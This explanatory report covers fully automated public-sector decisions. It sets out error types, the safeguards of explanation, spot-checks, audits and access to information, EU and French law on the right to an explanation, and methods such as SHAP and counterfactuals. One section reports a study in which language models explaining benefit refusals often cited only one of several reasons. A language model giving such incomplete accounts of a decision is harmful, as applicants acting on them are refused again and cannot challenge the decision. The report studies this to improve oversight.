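# Explanations, random checks, audits and access to information as controls on fully automated government decisions

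## What is a fully automated public decision, and what can go wrong with it?

A fully automated public decision is one that has a legal or similar effect on a person and that a public authority issues without an official examining the case. Common examples are tax assessments, customs clearances and grants of benefits. A person files an application or declaration, and software processes it with data from government registers and issues the decision. Agencies with many simple cases depend on this method. At Finnish Customs, software alone made about 13.4 million of the roughly 13.7 million decisions in 2024. Governments use explanations, random checks, system audits and access to information to keep such decisions lawful and correct, but how much each safeguard can do depends on what has gone wrong.

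### Deciding, advising and selecting

A public decision is fully automated only when software makes the decision itself. Much government software assists with decisions instead. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), an Australian guide for agencies, lists both kinds of use. Software that assists can recommend a decision to an official, show the official relevant legislation and case law, write a preliminary assessment, or gather facts by matching data from other sources. Legal writers often use "automation" more broadly. Jančát's *Automation of Processes in Public Administration* (2025), for example, includes procedures in which software carries out only some of the steps.

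When software only sorts cases or flags people for investigation, an official still decides each case, so the decision is not fully automated. Such software is easy to mistake for software that decides. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, examined both uses in European migration and asylum offices. In triage, a program grades each new application, for example by complexity, and passes it to an official with matching skills. In what she calls "automated suspicion", a program marks certain people as risky, and officials then question or investigate them. She argues that both uses can still do harm. A risk mark can bring delay and intrusive questions, and governments tend to answer criticism by saying that the tool did not make the final decision.

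It can be unclear whether a decision is fully automated when an official takes part only formally. An official who confirms every output with a click has not examined the case, so Palmiotto treats this "token gesture" as no human involvement at all. Whether the involvement is real depends on whether the official considered anything besides the output and had the competence and authority to overrule it. Even a conscientious official may rely too heavily on the software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of Dutch benefit software, describes a hypothetical caseworker who trusts an advisory program because it seems merely to implement the law. The caseworker overlooks an out-of-date register entry and wrongly denies the benefit. In a fully automated procedure, no caseworker has the chance to notice the entry, and the error goes straight into the decision.

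Officials still have a role in such procedures. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), staff determine in advance the conditions under which a case can be automated, and any case that doesn't meet them goes to an officer. In mixed procedures, an official first decides the part of a case that calls for judgement, and software completes the rest. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), proposes a separate class of "hybrid" decisions for combinations of human and machine.

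### Rule-based systems and learned models

A rule-based system is software that applies conditions people wrote in advance. In an example that Finnish legal scholars give in a 2024 study for the Nordic Council of Ministers, the program applies an age limit by working out the applicant's age from the date of birth in the application and comparing it with the limit. A benefit decision chains many such tests together, on residence, household size, income and so on, to produce a refusal or an amount. The method suits conditions that leave no room for judgement. Where the law does leave room, someone has to decide how to use it before the first case arrives, which Ferrari Zumbini calls the anticipation of discretion. In her example of a healthcare waiting list, the authority must fix once and for all how much a patient's age and the severity of the illness count, whereas an official could weigh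 them patient by patient.

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules people wrote by hand. Typically, developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit those outcomes. The finished model then gives each new case a score or a category, and the agency sets a threshold to turn scores into decisions. People choose the data, the outcome to predict and the threshold, but nobody writes down the grounds on which a particular applicant will fall above or below it. Experts can read the logic of some simpler models, which *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) calls "glass-box systems". Other models, including language models, which produce text from patterns in very large collections of writing, use too many numerical values for anyone to follow the calculation.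 *A Technical Typology* cautions that accurate prediction is not itself the goal in government, because decisions must also reflect public values.

### Kinds of error

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that automation increased efficiency and legal certainty in most cases, but that errors could have major consequences for individuals. A decision is wrong when it differs from what the law entitles the person to, given the true facts. Wrong decisions have several causes, and a fault in one applicant's data needs a different remedy from a fault in the program.

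The simplest kind of error is wrong data in a single case. An applicant mistypes an income, a clerk records a child twice, or a register still shows an address that someone left last year. The rules are sound, so the error does not affect other applicants. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study of the US food-assistance programme SNAP, draws on an official list of causes of error. These include applicants giving incomplete information and agencies disregarding what applicants reported, failing to verify it or entering it wrongly. The study assumes that software reading the case record could detect discrepancies in reported information but generally could not detect information that nobody reported. This assumption is plausible, though the study did not measure it, and it applies equally to a human checker who has only the record.

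A systematic error is one fault that produces the same wrong result in every case of a certain kind. Such errors often arise when people translate legislation into program conditions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns against conditions that narrow the scope of the legislation, and advises agencies to settle early what terms such as "spouse" or "income" mean when data pass from one database to another. Online forms can also cause errors, because if none of the available answers fits an applicant's situation, the decision may rest on too little information without anyone knowing that more was needed. *A Technical Typology* reports that failures in the benefit systems of several US states typically came from incorrectly coded rules or distortions of policy in the software, not from statistical learning. An official's misreading of a provision affects only the cases that official decides, while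 the same error in a program affects everyone's, although a single correction to the program fixes all future cases.

Correct results do not prove that the rules behind them are correct. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of test collections for automated legal decisions, describes a tax program with two faults that cancel out. In the test case, a taxpayer named Alice may claim exemptions of $2,000 each for herself and her dependent father, Bob. The program counts Bob twice and Alice not at all, which gives the correct total of $4,000. A check that compares only totals would miss both faults, but the same logic would give a taxpayer without dependants no exemption.

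A program can apply an unlawful rule even when it has no programming fault. This happens when the agency's own policy conflicts with the legislation and the programmers have coded the policy faithfully. Tests that compare the software with the policy will not detect the conflict. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends attaching to every rule a reference to the section of the act it comes from, and checking any rule taken from policy against the act, since policy documents can lag behind legislative changes. A fixed rule may also be unlawful if the law requires an authority to consider each person's circumstances, because a rigid threshold rules that out. Ferrari Zumbini discusses this problem under the heading of discretion. An agency will usually admit a coding mistake once someone points it out, but may well defend its policy.

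A system treats a group unequally when it burdens that group more than others without a good reason. A rule worded the same for everyone may still fall mainly on people with irregular incomes, for example, and a learned model may repeat the patterns of past decisions. Whether treatment is unequal depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, an investigative newsroom's account of its methods, notes that academics have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible. Governments often prefer to look at whether a model's predictions are reliable, while civil rights groups look at who is disproportionately investigated.

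A system can treat two groups equally on one reasonable measure and unequally on another. In a made-up example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 in A and 200 in B are ineligible. The system refuses 100 people in A, 80 of them rightly, and 200 people in B, 160 of them rightly, so 80 per cent of refusals are correct in both groups. But it wrongly refuses 20 of the 900 eligible people in A, or 2.2 per cent, and 40 of the 800 in B, or 5 per cent, which makes an eligible person in B more than twice as likely to be refused.

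A system that worked well at the start can get worse as circumstances change. The law may change while the program stays the same, or the agency may update the program but then apply the new rule to a claim for last year, when the old one was in force. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to keep earlier versions of their rules in working order for this reason. Applicants may also differ from the people in a learned model's training data. People's lives change too. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ineffective processing of changed circumstances in the social insurance system* (2026) found that two Swedish agencies did not process changes, such as those in income and housing costs, effectively enough, which created a risk of incorrect payments and large repayment demands.

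Any of these faults can favour the recipient. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) examined decisions on the income figure that underlies Swedish sickness and parental benefits. The figure normally matched people's actual income, but it was too low in some types of case and too high in others. The largest discrepancy arose mainly because many applicants had confirmed old details that were no longer correct. Errors in the recipient's favour are harder to notice, since few people complain about receiving money, and they can still harm the recipient if the agency later reclaims it. A system's design also affects whether its errors favour the recipient. Palmiotto describes immigration systems that automate only positive decisions and leave every other application to a caseworker. In such a system, any wrong decision that no official has seen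 is a wrongful approval.

### The four safeguards

The person concerned receives an explanation with the decision or on request afterwards. It can be a statement of reasons (the legal grounds and facts that the agency gives) or a causal explanation (an account of what in the system and its data actually produced the result). An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system reached its result.

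In a random check, or spot-check, an official fully examines cases picked by chance and sees everything in their files. The check can happen before or after the decisions go out. In risk-based selection, the agency instead picks cases because they look suspicious or error-prone.

In a system audit, someone who does not run the system, such as a national audit office, examines its rules, code, data and results. The audit can take place before launch or at any time afterwards. Because the auditor examines the whole system, they can compare groups of cases that no single applicant sees together.

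Access to information can be personal or public. Personal access, usually given after a decision, lets people see the information about their own case and how the agency processed it. Public access lets anyone, including journalists and researchers, obtain government documents about the system at any time. Some of this material may be public without a request. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate, with examples and the policies that govern them.

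### An invented example: the heating allowance

This example uses an invented agency and invented figures. The agency pays a heating allowance to low-income households and uses a rule-based system that issues 200,000 fully automated decisions a year. Each decision is either an approval or a refusal. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out errors in the amount paid. Someone who knew the true facts of every case and the correct reading of the law would sort the year's decisions as follows.

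| Decisions in one year (invented figures) | Number | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals and refusals | 193,600 | 96.8% |
| Scattered wrongful refusals | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| Wrongful refusals of one group under a single mistaken rule | 400 | 0.2% |
| Wrongful approvals | 2,000 | 1.0% |

The 4,000 scattered refusals have thousands of separate causes, such as a mistyped income or a register entry that still includes an adult child's wages. The 2,000 wrongful approvals come from similar errors in the applicant's favour and from unreported income.

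The 400 are tenants who pay for their heating as part of the rent. The law entitles them to the allowance, but the program requires a separate heating bill, so it refuses them all. They account for one in eleven of the 4,400 wrongful refusals and one in 500 of all decisions. Removing that requirement would prevent all such refusals in future, but the agency would have to correct the other 4,000 household by household.

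## What must a government agency explain about an automated decision?

In most European legal systems, ordinary administrative law requires an agency that refuses an application to tell the applicant why, whether an official or a program made the decision. EU data protection law adds a right to an explanation of the automated processing, and France has a stricter rule for public algorithms. The EU's AI Act contains a further right, but it is unclear when people will be able to use it in practice. Lawyers disagree about how much the newer rights should add, especially about whether a person needs to know how the software reached its result.

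### The duty to give reasons

The duty to explain exists mainly so that people can challenge decisions in court. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019), which compares the law of Denmark, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, traces the duty's history to that need. A person who knows the grounds of a refusal can judge whether to appeal and what to argue, and a court that knows them can check whether the decision was lawful. The duty also disciplines officials, because an official who has to write down the grounds must first compare the facts with the legal conditions, and may notice that the two don't match.

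Automation weakens this discipline because nobody writes reasons for the individual case. Staff draft standard paragraphs when they set up the system, and the program inserts the one for whichever condition the applicant failed. Writing these paragraphs may still lead staff to notice a badly worded rule, but it can't make anyone recheck a particular household's income.

According to Olsen and colleagues, adequate reasons generally contain the legal provisions behind the decision, the important facts of the case, and the main links between the two, including any judgement the agency exercised. They give the example of a Danish parent who cares for a sick child at home and claims compensation for lost earnings. The illness must be serious, chronic or long-term. If the municipality refuses because the illness isn't serious enough, it should name the illness and explain how it differs from illnesses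 that qualify.

Agencies do not have to give reasons for every decision. Danish law does not require reasons when applicants get everything they asked for, and German law has a similar exception. Someone whose application is wrongly approved may therefore get no explanation that could reveal the mistake.

Germany also has an exception for automation. Section 39 of its Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a written decision to include the essential factual and legal grounds, but it excuses an agency that issues many similar decisions, or uses automatic equipment, if the circumstances do not call for reasons. An agency therefore cannot omit reasons just because it used automation, and it would find it hard to argue that an unexpected refusal needs none. Book X of the Social Code, which governs procedure for most German benefits, contains the same exception but gives the person a year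 to demand written reasons.

### The GDPR: from notice to challenge

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how companies and public authorities use information about identifiable people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or legislation authorises the decision and contains suitable measures to protect the person. Government agencies normally need such legislation to make these decisions.

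The wording of Article 22 leaves a gap for public decisions. It guarantees the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision only where the automation rests on a contract or consent. For decisions that legislation authorises, it requires "suitable measures" without listing them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely closed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), where it held that such legislation must provide at least these three rights.

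Articles 13 to 15 require an agency to tell people that it uses automated decision-making and what consequences this has, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 applies when the agency collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it obtains data elsewhere. In the heating-allowance example, the application form would carry a notice under Article 13. Income data from the tax register would fall under Article 14, but that article exempts data transfers expressly provided for in legislation that also protects the person's interests.

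These notices usually come before the decision, so they can only describe the system in general terms. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same kind of information after the decision, when it can concern their own case. They can also ask for a copy of their data. The agency has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex, which can be too slow for an appeal. In Germany, for example, an applicant generally has one month to object to a decision, so the agency's answer may arrive after the deadline. A statement of reasons avoids this delay because it comes with the decision.

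The GDPR protects only individuals, so a company cannot use it to find out why software rejected its customs declaration. The duty to explain the logic also applies mostly to solely automated decisions, so an agency could try to avoid it by having an official confirm each result.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a poor score for a loan applicant, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The CJEU disagreed. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a legal commentary, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to disclose it. The same reasoning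 probably covers a benefits agency that relies heavily on a score from a contractor or another authority, even if an official formally decides the case.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (case C-203/22), the CJEU decided how much an organisation must explain, which SCHUFA had left open. The case arose when a mobile phone operator refused CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated her credit was very good.

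An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered that the company had complied. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

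The CJEU confirmed that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. Lawyers had disputed this for years, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. The company had to explain to CK, concisely and in plain terms, the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because most people could not follow them. But the operator must still explain its system, however complex it is. The court added that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

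The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation has to be faithful to how the decision was made, as well as understandable. CK had received a plausible account that did not fit the refusal, and the court required the company to explain how it had obtained the result that counted against her. It is less clear how the person affected can check that an explanation is faithful. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and noted that CK could check the accuracy of her own data through her ordinary right to see them.

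Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that no such general rule is permissible. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about third parties, such as other customers' scores. The person may receive only part of the information, but should not be refused all of it. Although the dispute concerned a private company, the GDPR also binds public authorities, so an agency that has bought its software cannot refuse an explanation merely by citing the supplier's trade secrets.

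Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a draft from the Council, where the member states' governments sit, that appeared to have dropped the change. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should follow in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. The two will then negotiate, and the present Article 22 applies until they produce a new law.

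### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems by area of use and includes those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

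Article 86 may add little for fully automated decisions about individuals, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Article 15 of the GDPR usually provides it. Article 86 is more useful where an official makes the decision based on the system's output.

Many government programs probably fall outside the act. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out operations under rules written by people, such as the heating-allowance system. But the boundary is not sharp, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, adds a classification of AI technologies for the bodies that certify them that includes expert systems, which also apply rules written by people.

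Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date of the AI Act. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change that date but postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

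The right may nevertheless have little effect before December 2027, because the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. An agency could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so the right does not depend on the postponed rules.

The wait may be longer for older systems. High-risk systems already in use when the main rules start come under the act only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

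### The French rule

French law is more specific. Under a 2016 act, an agency that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, the agency must also explain how and how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used and where the data came from, what parameters and weights it applied to the person's case, and what operations it carried out. A fully automated decision that lacks this notice is void.

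In 2018 the French parliament allowed agencies to make more decisions by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, upheld the change in decision 2018-765 DC, relying on several safeguards. The agency must be able to explain to the person, intelligibly and in detail, how the algorithm dealt with their case. It may not use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if disclosing the algorithm's main principles would reveal certain secrets, such as those of national defence. If the person appeals to the agency, whoever decides the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone.

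The Council also concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This rules out full automation with a model that keeps adjusting itself as new cases arrive, but not with one that developers train once and the agency then tests, approves and leaves unchanged. The agency must still be able to explain in detail what the fixed model did in each case, which may be impossible for more complex models. EU law requires that the person receive an adequate explanation. The French rule also requires the agency to be capable of giving one before it fully automates the decision.

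### Should machines meet a higher standard than officials?

Olsen and colleagues argue that an agency which uses AI should explain its decisions as well as an agency with human officials does, and that the law should not require more. Nobody expects a municipality to describe what happens in a caseworker's brain or supply the caseworker's biography. That information would be useless to a parent whose claim was refused, because it would not connect the refusal to the law. In their view, the calculations inside a model are legally irrelevant for the same reason. They support research into more transparent models but object to making transparency a condition for lawful use, since this would hold machines to a standard that existing law does not set and would delay useful systems.

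Olsen and colleagues apply this argument to procedures in which AI drafts a decision and a caseworker checks it, and leave full automation to later studies. This restriction matters because the human standard relies partly on a person having considered the case. A caseworker who signs a draft has, ideally, compared the facts with the law and can answer questions about the decision in ordinary language. In a fully automated procedure, no official has formed a view of the case before the letter goes out. Olsen and colleagues accept that caseworkers may simply approve whatever the software drafts, but they see this as a problem only if the drafts are legally worse than human work. They would test this through a blind comparison of human and machine decisions.

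The comparison with the brain also has a weakness, because an official's real motives matter in law. If an official refuses a benefit because of the applicant's ethnicity, a well-written letter citing some other ground does not make the refusal lawful. Courts investigate such suspicions by questioning the official and reading internal messages. Nobody can question a model in that way, so the evidence has to come from its data and calculations. Olsen and colleagues themselves note that a learned model can pick up on gender, income or even the punctuation in case notes, none of which may be a valid ground for the decision.

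By contrast, Fink and Finck's *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022), on EU institutions that use AI to inform their decisions, concludes that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear. It found that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled these gaps. The paper predates both CJEU judgments and the final AI Act, so some of the gaps may have narrowed. For solely automated decisions, Article 15 of the GDPR now clearly requires more than the human standard, since it covers the procedure the system actually applied.

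### One refusal, explained in two ways

The heating-allowance example makes it possible to test both positions. Suppose that the allowance is for low-income households "that bear the cost of heating their home". One of the tenants whose rent includes heating applies and leaves the field for a heating bill empty. The agency could send the following statement of reasons:

> We refuse your application for the heating allowance. Under section 3 of the Heating Allowance Act, the allowance is for low-income households that bear the cost of heating their home. You did not enter the amount of a heating bill. We therefore find that you do not bear this cost.

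A causal explanation of the same refusal might read:

> Our software decided your application without an official. It took your income from the tax register and your address from the population register, and both met the conditions. It then checked the "heating bill" field of your form, which was empty. The software refuses every application in which this field is empty. If you had entered any amount above zero, it would have approved yours.

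The statement of reasons contains the law, the facts and the link between them, as Olsen and colleagues require, and the error is in the link. Without knowing anything about software, the tenant can object that people without a heating bill may still pay for heating. This supports the human standard, but much depends on how fully the agency explains the link. If the agency had written only "You do not bear the cost of heating your home" in place of the last two sentences, the tenant would see that the agency was wrong but not why. The tenant might take it for a mix-up in one file and would have no reason to suspect a faulty rule.

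The causal explanation identifies the empty field and shows that the software treats everyone in this position the same way. A tenants' association that saw this explanation could guess that many other refusals were wrong. But it does not mention the Act, so a tenant who reads only this explanation cannot tell that the requirement is unlawful. Some tenants might enter an invented amount next time. To challenge the rule, the tenant needs to know both what the law requires and what the program tested.

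Whether an explanation helps applicants find errors in their own data depends mainly on how much factual detail it gives. Suppose an applicant's household income is too high only because a register still includes an adult son's wages. If the letter gives only the total, the applicant may assume it is right. A breakdown by person and source would reveal the error at once, and the agency could include it in either kind of explanation.

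The standard for human decisions is largely adequate for a rule-based system, provided that the agency states the condition the program actually tested, but it is not enough for a learned model that decides alone. Suppose a model estimates from the rent, the postcode and the age of the building whether a household pays for its own heating, and the agency sends the short statement of reasons whenever the answer is no. The letter would look adequate by the human standard, but the tenant would not know that the postcode had counted against them. The model's inner workings are legally relevant here because the Act does not allow for the use of the postcode, which might disadvantage an ethnic minority.

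### What legal experts made of technical explanations

Computer scientists have developed many methods for explaining learned models, but few people had asked lawyers whether the resulting explanations meet legal requirements. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked this question using an invented application for bank credit. They showed explanations of the automated decision to selected academics and practitioners who work on law and AI, collected nine valid questionnaires, and then interviewed six legal professionals.

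The explanations included two common types. One listed how much each piece of data contributed to the result, as calculated by a method called SHAP. If a model approves 60 per cent of applicants on average but gives one applicant a 35 per cent chance of approval, SHAP might attribute a 30-point decrease to the applicant's low income and a 5-point increase to long employment. The other type, called contrastive, presented a similar case with a different result, such as an applicant with a slightly higher income whom the model would have accepted.

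The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. They had mixed opinions on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and State and colleagues could not say that any one method complied. The experts judged an explanation largely by whether it would help people exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision. The study also discusses the conflicting interests of the organisation that provides an explanation and the person who receives it. This conflict matters in practice because the organisation usually chooses the method, and several accurate explanations of one decision may differ in how much they help the person contest it.

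Nine questionnaires can show what kinds of objection lawyers raise, but not how common each is. The participants were also specialists judging a bank's decision, and people applying for a benefit might find the same material harder. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Contrastive explanations provide this kind of information, so the findings still raise doubts about the court's suggestion. For example, a tenant who learns that a heating bill would have led to approval knows how to get a different result, but not whether the agency was entitled to ask for the bill.

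## Does the explanation match how the decision was made?

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an organisation to explain the procedure it actually applied, but a convincing explanation does not prove that the system worked that way. How easily an agency can give a faithful explanation depends on the system. A rule-based system can record each condition it tests. For a complex learned model, the agency has to estimate afterwards which factors mattered, and different methods can give different accounts of the same refusal. Language models write fluent reasons regardless of how the result was produced, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that these reasons often left out a factor that had changed the answer.

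### A list of the conditions applied

Suppose that the heating allowance has an income limit of €24,000 a year per household. A tenant whose rent includes heating applies, and the population register still lists an adult son who has moved out. The program could attach this list to its refusal:

| Condition the program tested | Legal basis | Value and source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant has a registered address | Section 2 | Yes (population register) | Met |
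| Household income is €24,000 or less | Section 3 | €27,400: applicant €16,200, son €11,200 (tax register) | Not met |
| "Heating bill" field is above zero | Section 3 | Empty (application form) | Not met |

The list is a faithful explanation if the program writes it while deciding the case. This practice is called logging, which Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) describe in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* as recording a program's actions in a file immediately before or after they happen. Standard paragraphs that staff write separately are less reliable, because a programmer may change a condition and forget to update the matching paragraph. The letters will then cite a rule that the program no longer applies.

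A list can accurately describe a program that does not match the law. The list should therefore show each condition as the programmers coded it, next to the provision it implements. The last row does this, so the tenant can see that the program checks for an amount in a field, which section 3 does not require.

Real benefit decisions may involve hundreds of conditions, and Beaudouin and colleagues point out that rule-based systems can also become too complex to understand. An agency can keep the full list on file and send the applicant only the failed conditions, but it should include every failed one. If the program stops at the first failure, the tenant above learns only about the income. The tenant gets the register corrected and applies again, but is then refused because of the heating bill.

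*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this problem in explanations that language models write for decisions by rule-based systems. The study gave 20 models the rules, the application and the refusal, and asked them to explain the refusal. Three of its seven sets of rules came from US programmes: food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one public-housing case, a family had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred it from the programme. One model mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but if the family had acted on it by reducing its assets, it would have been refused again.

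Arunkumar V counts an explanation as useful in this sense if changing the facts it cites, without applying for something else, could reverse the decision. When several reasons each justify a refusal, the explanation has to cite at least one fact from every reason. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others, and assets and home ownership have no fact in common.

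Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37 per cent failed this test. The strongest commercial models passed it in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons, and the weakest model in 23 per cent. Checking whether the cited reasons were correct barely helped to find the failures. The cases came from all possible combinations of facts, not from real applicants, so the study does not show how often people are refused for several reasons at once. Agencies can avoid the problem by having the program that applied the rules list every failed condition. A language model, if they use one, then only has to put the list into plain words.

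### Three methods for learned models

A learned model has no list of legal conditions to record. Suppose the earlier model, which uses the rent, the postcode and the age of the building, estimates how likely a household is to pay for its own heating. The agency refuses the allowance if the estimate is below 50 per cent. One applicant pays €900 a month for a flat in a 1975 building in a postcode called North. All figures in this example are invented.

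The agency could choose a model simple enough to read, such as a table of points. Every household starts with 5 points. It loses 2 if the rent is above €800, loses 2 if it lives in North, and gains 1 if the building dates from before 1960. The agency approves households with at least 3 points. This applicant has 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the agency refuses the application. The sum is the whole calculation, so anyone who sees it has a faithful explanation. The deduction for North may still be unlawful, but the applicant can see it and challenge it. However, a short table may predict less accurately than a complex model, for instance if the effect of a high rent depends on the building's age.

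If the agency uses a complex model instead, it can estimate how much each factor contributed. Shapley values, which the SHAP method calculates, come from a problem in game theory: how to divide a joint gain fairly among players who contributed to it together. Here the "players" are the factors, and what they divide is the gap between an average estimate and the estimate for this applicant. To leave a factor out, the method replaces the applicant's value with values from other people and averages the model's results. Assume that the age of the building makes no difference in this case:

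| Facts about the applicant used | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Rent only | 50% |
| Postcode only | 40% |
| Rent and postcode | 20% |

A factor's contribution depends on the order in which the method adds the factors. If the rent comes first, it lowers the estimate by 10 points, and the postcode then lowers it by another 30. If the postcode comes first, each lowers the estimate by 20 points. The Shapley value is a factor's average contribution over all orders, which is −15 for the rent and −25 for the postcode. These add up to the full drop of 40 points. With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

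A contrastive explanation is also called counterfactual when it names a change, ideally the smallest, that would have reversed the result. Software finds this change by altering the input and rerunning the model. For this applicant, a rent of €800 might raise the estimate to 35 per cent and a rent of €700 to 50 per cent, which is enough for approval. The letter could read, "If your rent had been €700, we would have approved your application." Changing only the postcode might raise the estimate to 55 per cent, which would also be enough.

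Shapley values show that the postcode contributed most to the refusal, but the letter about the rent does not mention the postcode. Both explanations are accurate, because Shapley values measure contributions while the letter describes a change that would reverse the result. Someone has to decide whether a €200 lower rent or a different postcode is the smaller change, because the model does not define how to compare them.

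Shapley values also depend on the group the method compares the applicant with. If the applicant and everyone in the group pay €900 in rent, the rent contributes nothing, because replacing one €900 rent with another doesn't change the model's result. A statement that the rent "contributed −15 points" therefore means little unless the agency names the group. Replacing values one at a time can create households that hardly exist, such as one paying a luxury rent in a block of tiny flats, and the model's results for these may be arbitrary.

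Other methods add their own error. LIME, for example, builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to the applicant's, then explains the simple model, so the explanation is only as accurate as the imitation. An agency that relies on any of these methods should settle the method, the comparison group and the definition of "smallest" before it issues decisions, and disclose them. Otherwise it could choose whichever explanation is easiest to defend for each refusal.

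Even a faithful explanation may not help the applicant. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, distinguishes the ability to cite facts that support the current answer from the ability to identify a realistic change that would make another answer right, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other. The tenant in North may learn exactly what counted and still have no realistic way to change it.

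### The bouncer problem

An organisation can also deliberately hide the real reason for a decision behind a harmless one. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such an organisation to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as white shoes. A guest who is turned away can see that their shoes are white, but cannot check whether the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes.

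Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a person with a single decision and a single explanation cannot tell whether the explanation matches how the decision was made. For any one refusal, some lawful rule would have led to the same result, so the explanation could always be true. Their proof concerns an organisation that sets out to deceive, but an applicant cannot detect an honest mistake in the explanation either, because it looks the same from outside.

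Comparing two explanations can reveal a contradiction that neither shows alone. Suppose Ms Lind and Mr Berg have the same income, pay the same €900 rent and live in buildings from 1975, but only she lives in North. The agency refuses her application and writes: "We assume that heating is included in every rent above €800." It approves his. Her letter agrees with everything she knows about her own case, and he has no reason to complain. They find the contradiction only when they compare letters, because a rule for every rent above €800 would have led to a refusal for him as well. Something the letter left out must have made the difference, and the postcode is the obvious candidate. In Le Merrer and Trédan's own example, two guests are dressed alike, and the bouncer admits the one aged 49 but not the one aged 62.

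Comparing two cases can test an explanation only if the letter states a general condition. "Your rent counted against your application" could be true of Ms Lind whatever happened to Mr Berg, so no second case could contradict it. Vague explanations therefore protect the agency and make its decisions harder for anyone else to check. A contradiction may also have an innocent cause, such as a program update between the two decisions, and the agency should be able to show this from its records.

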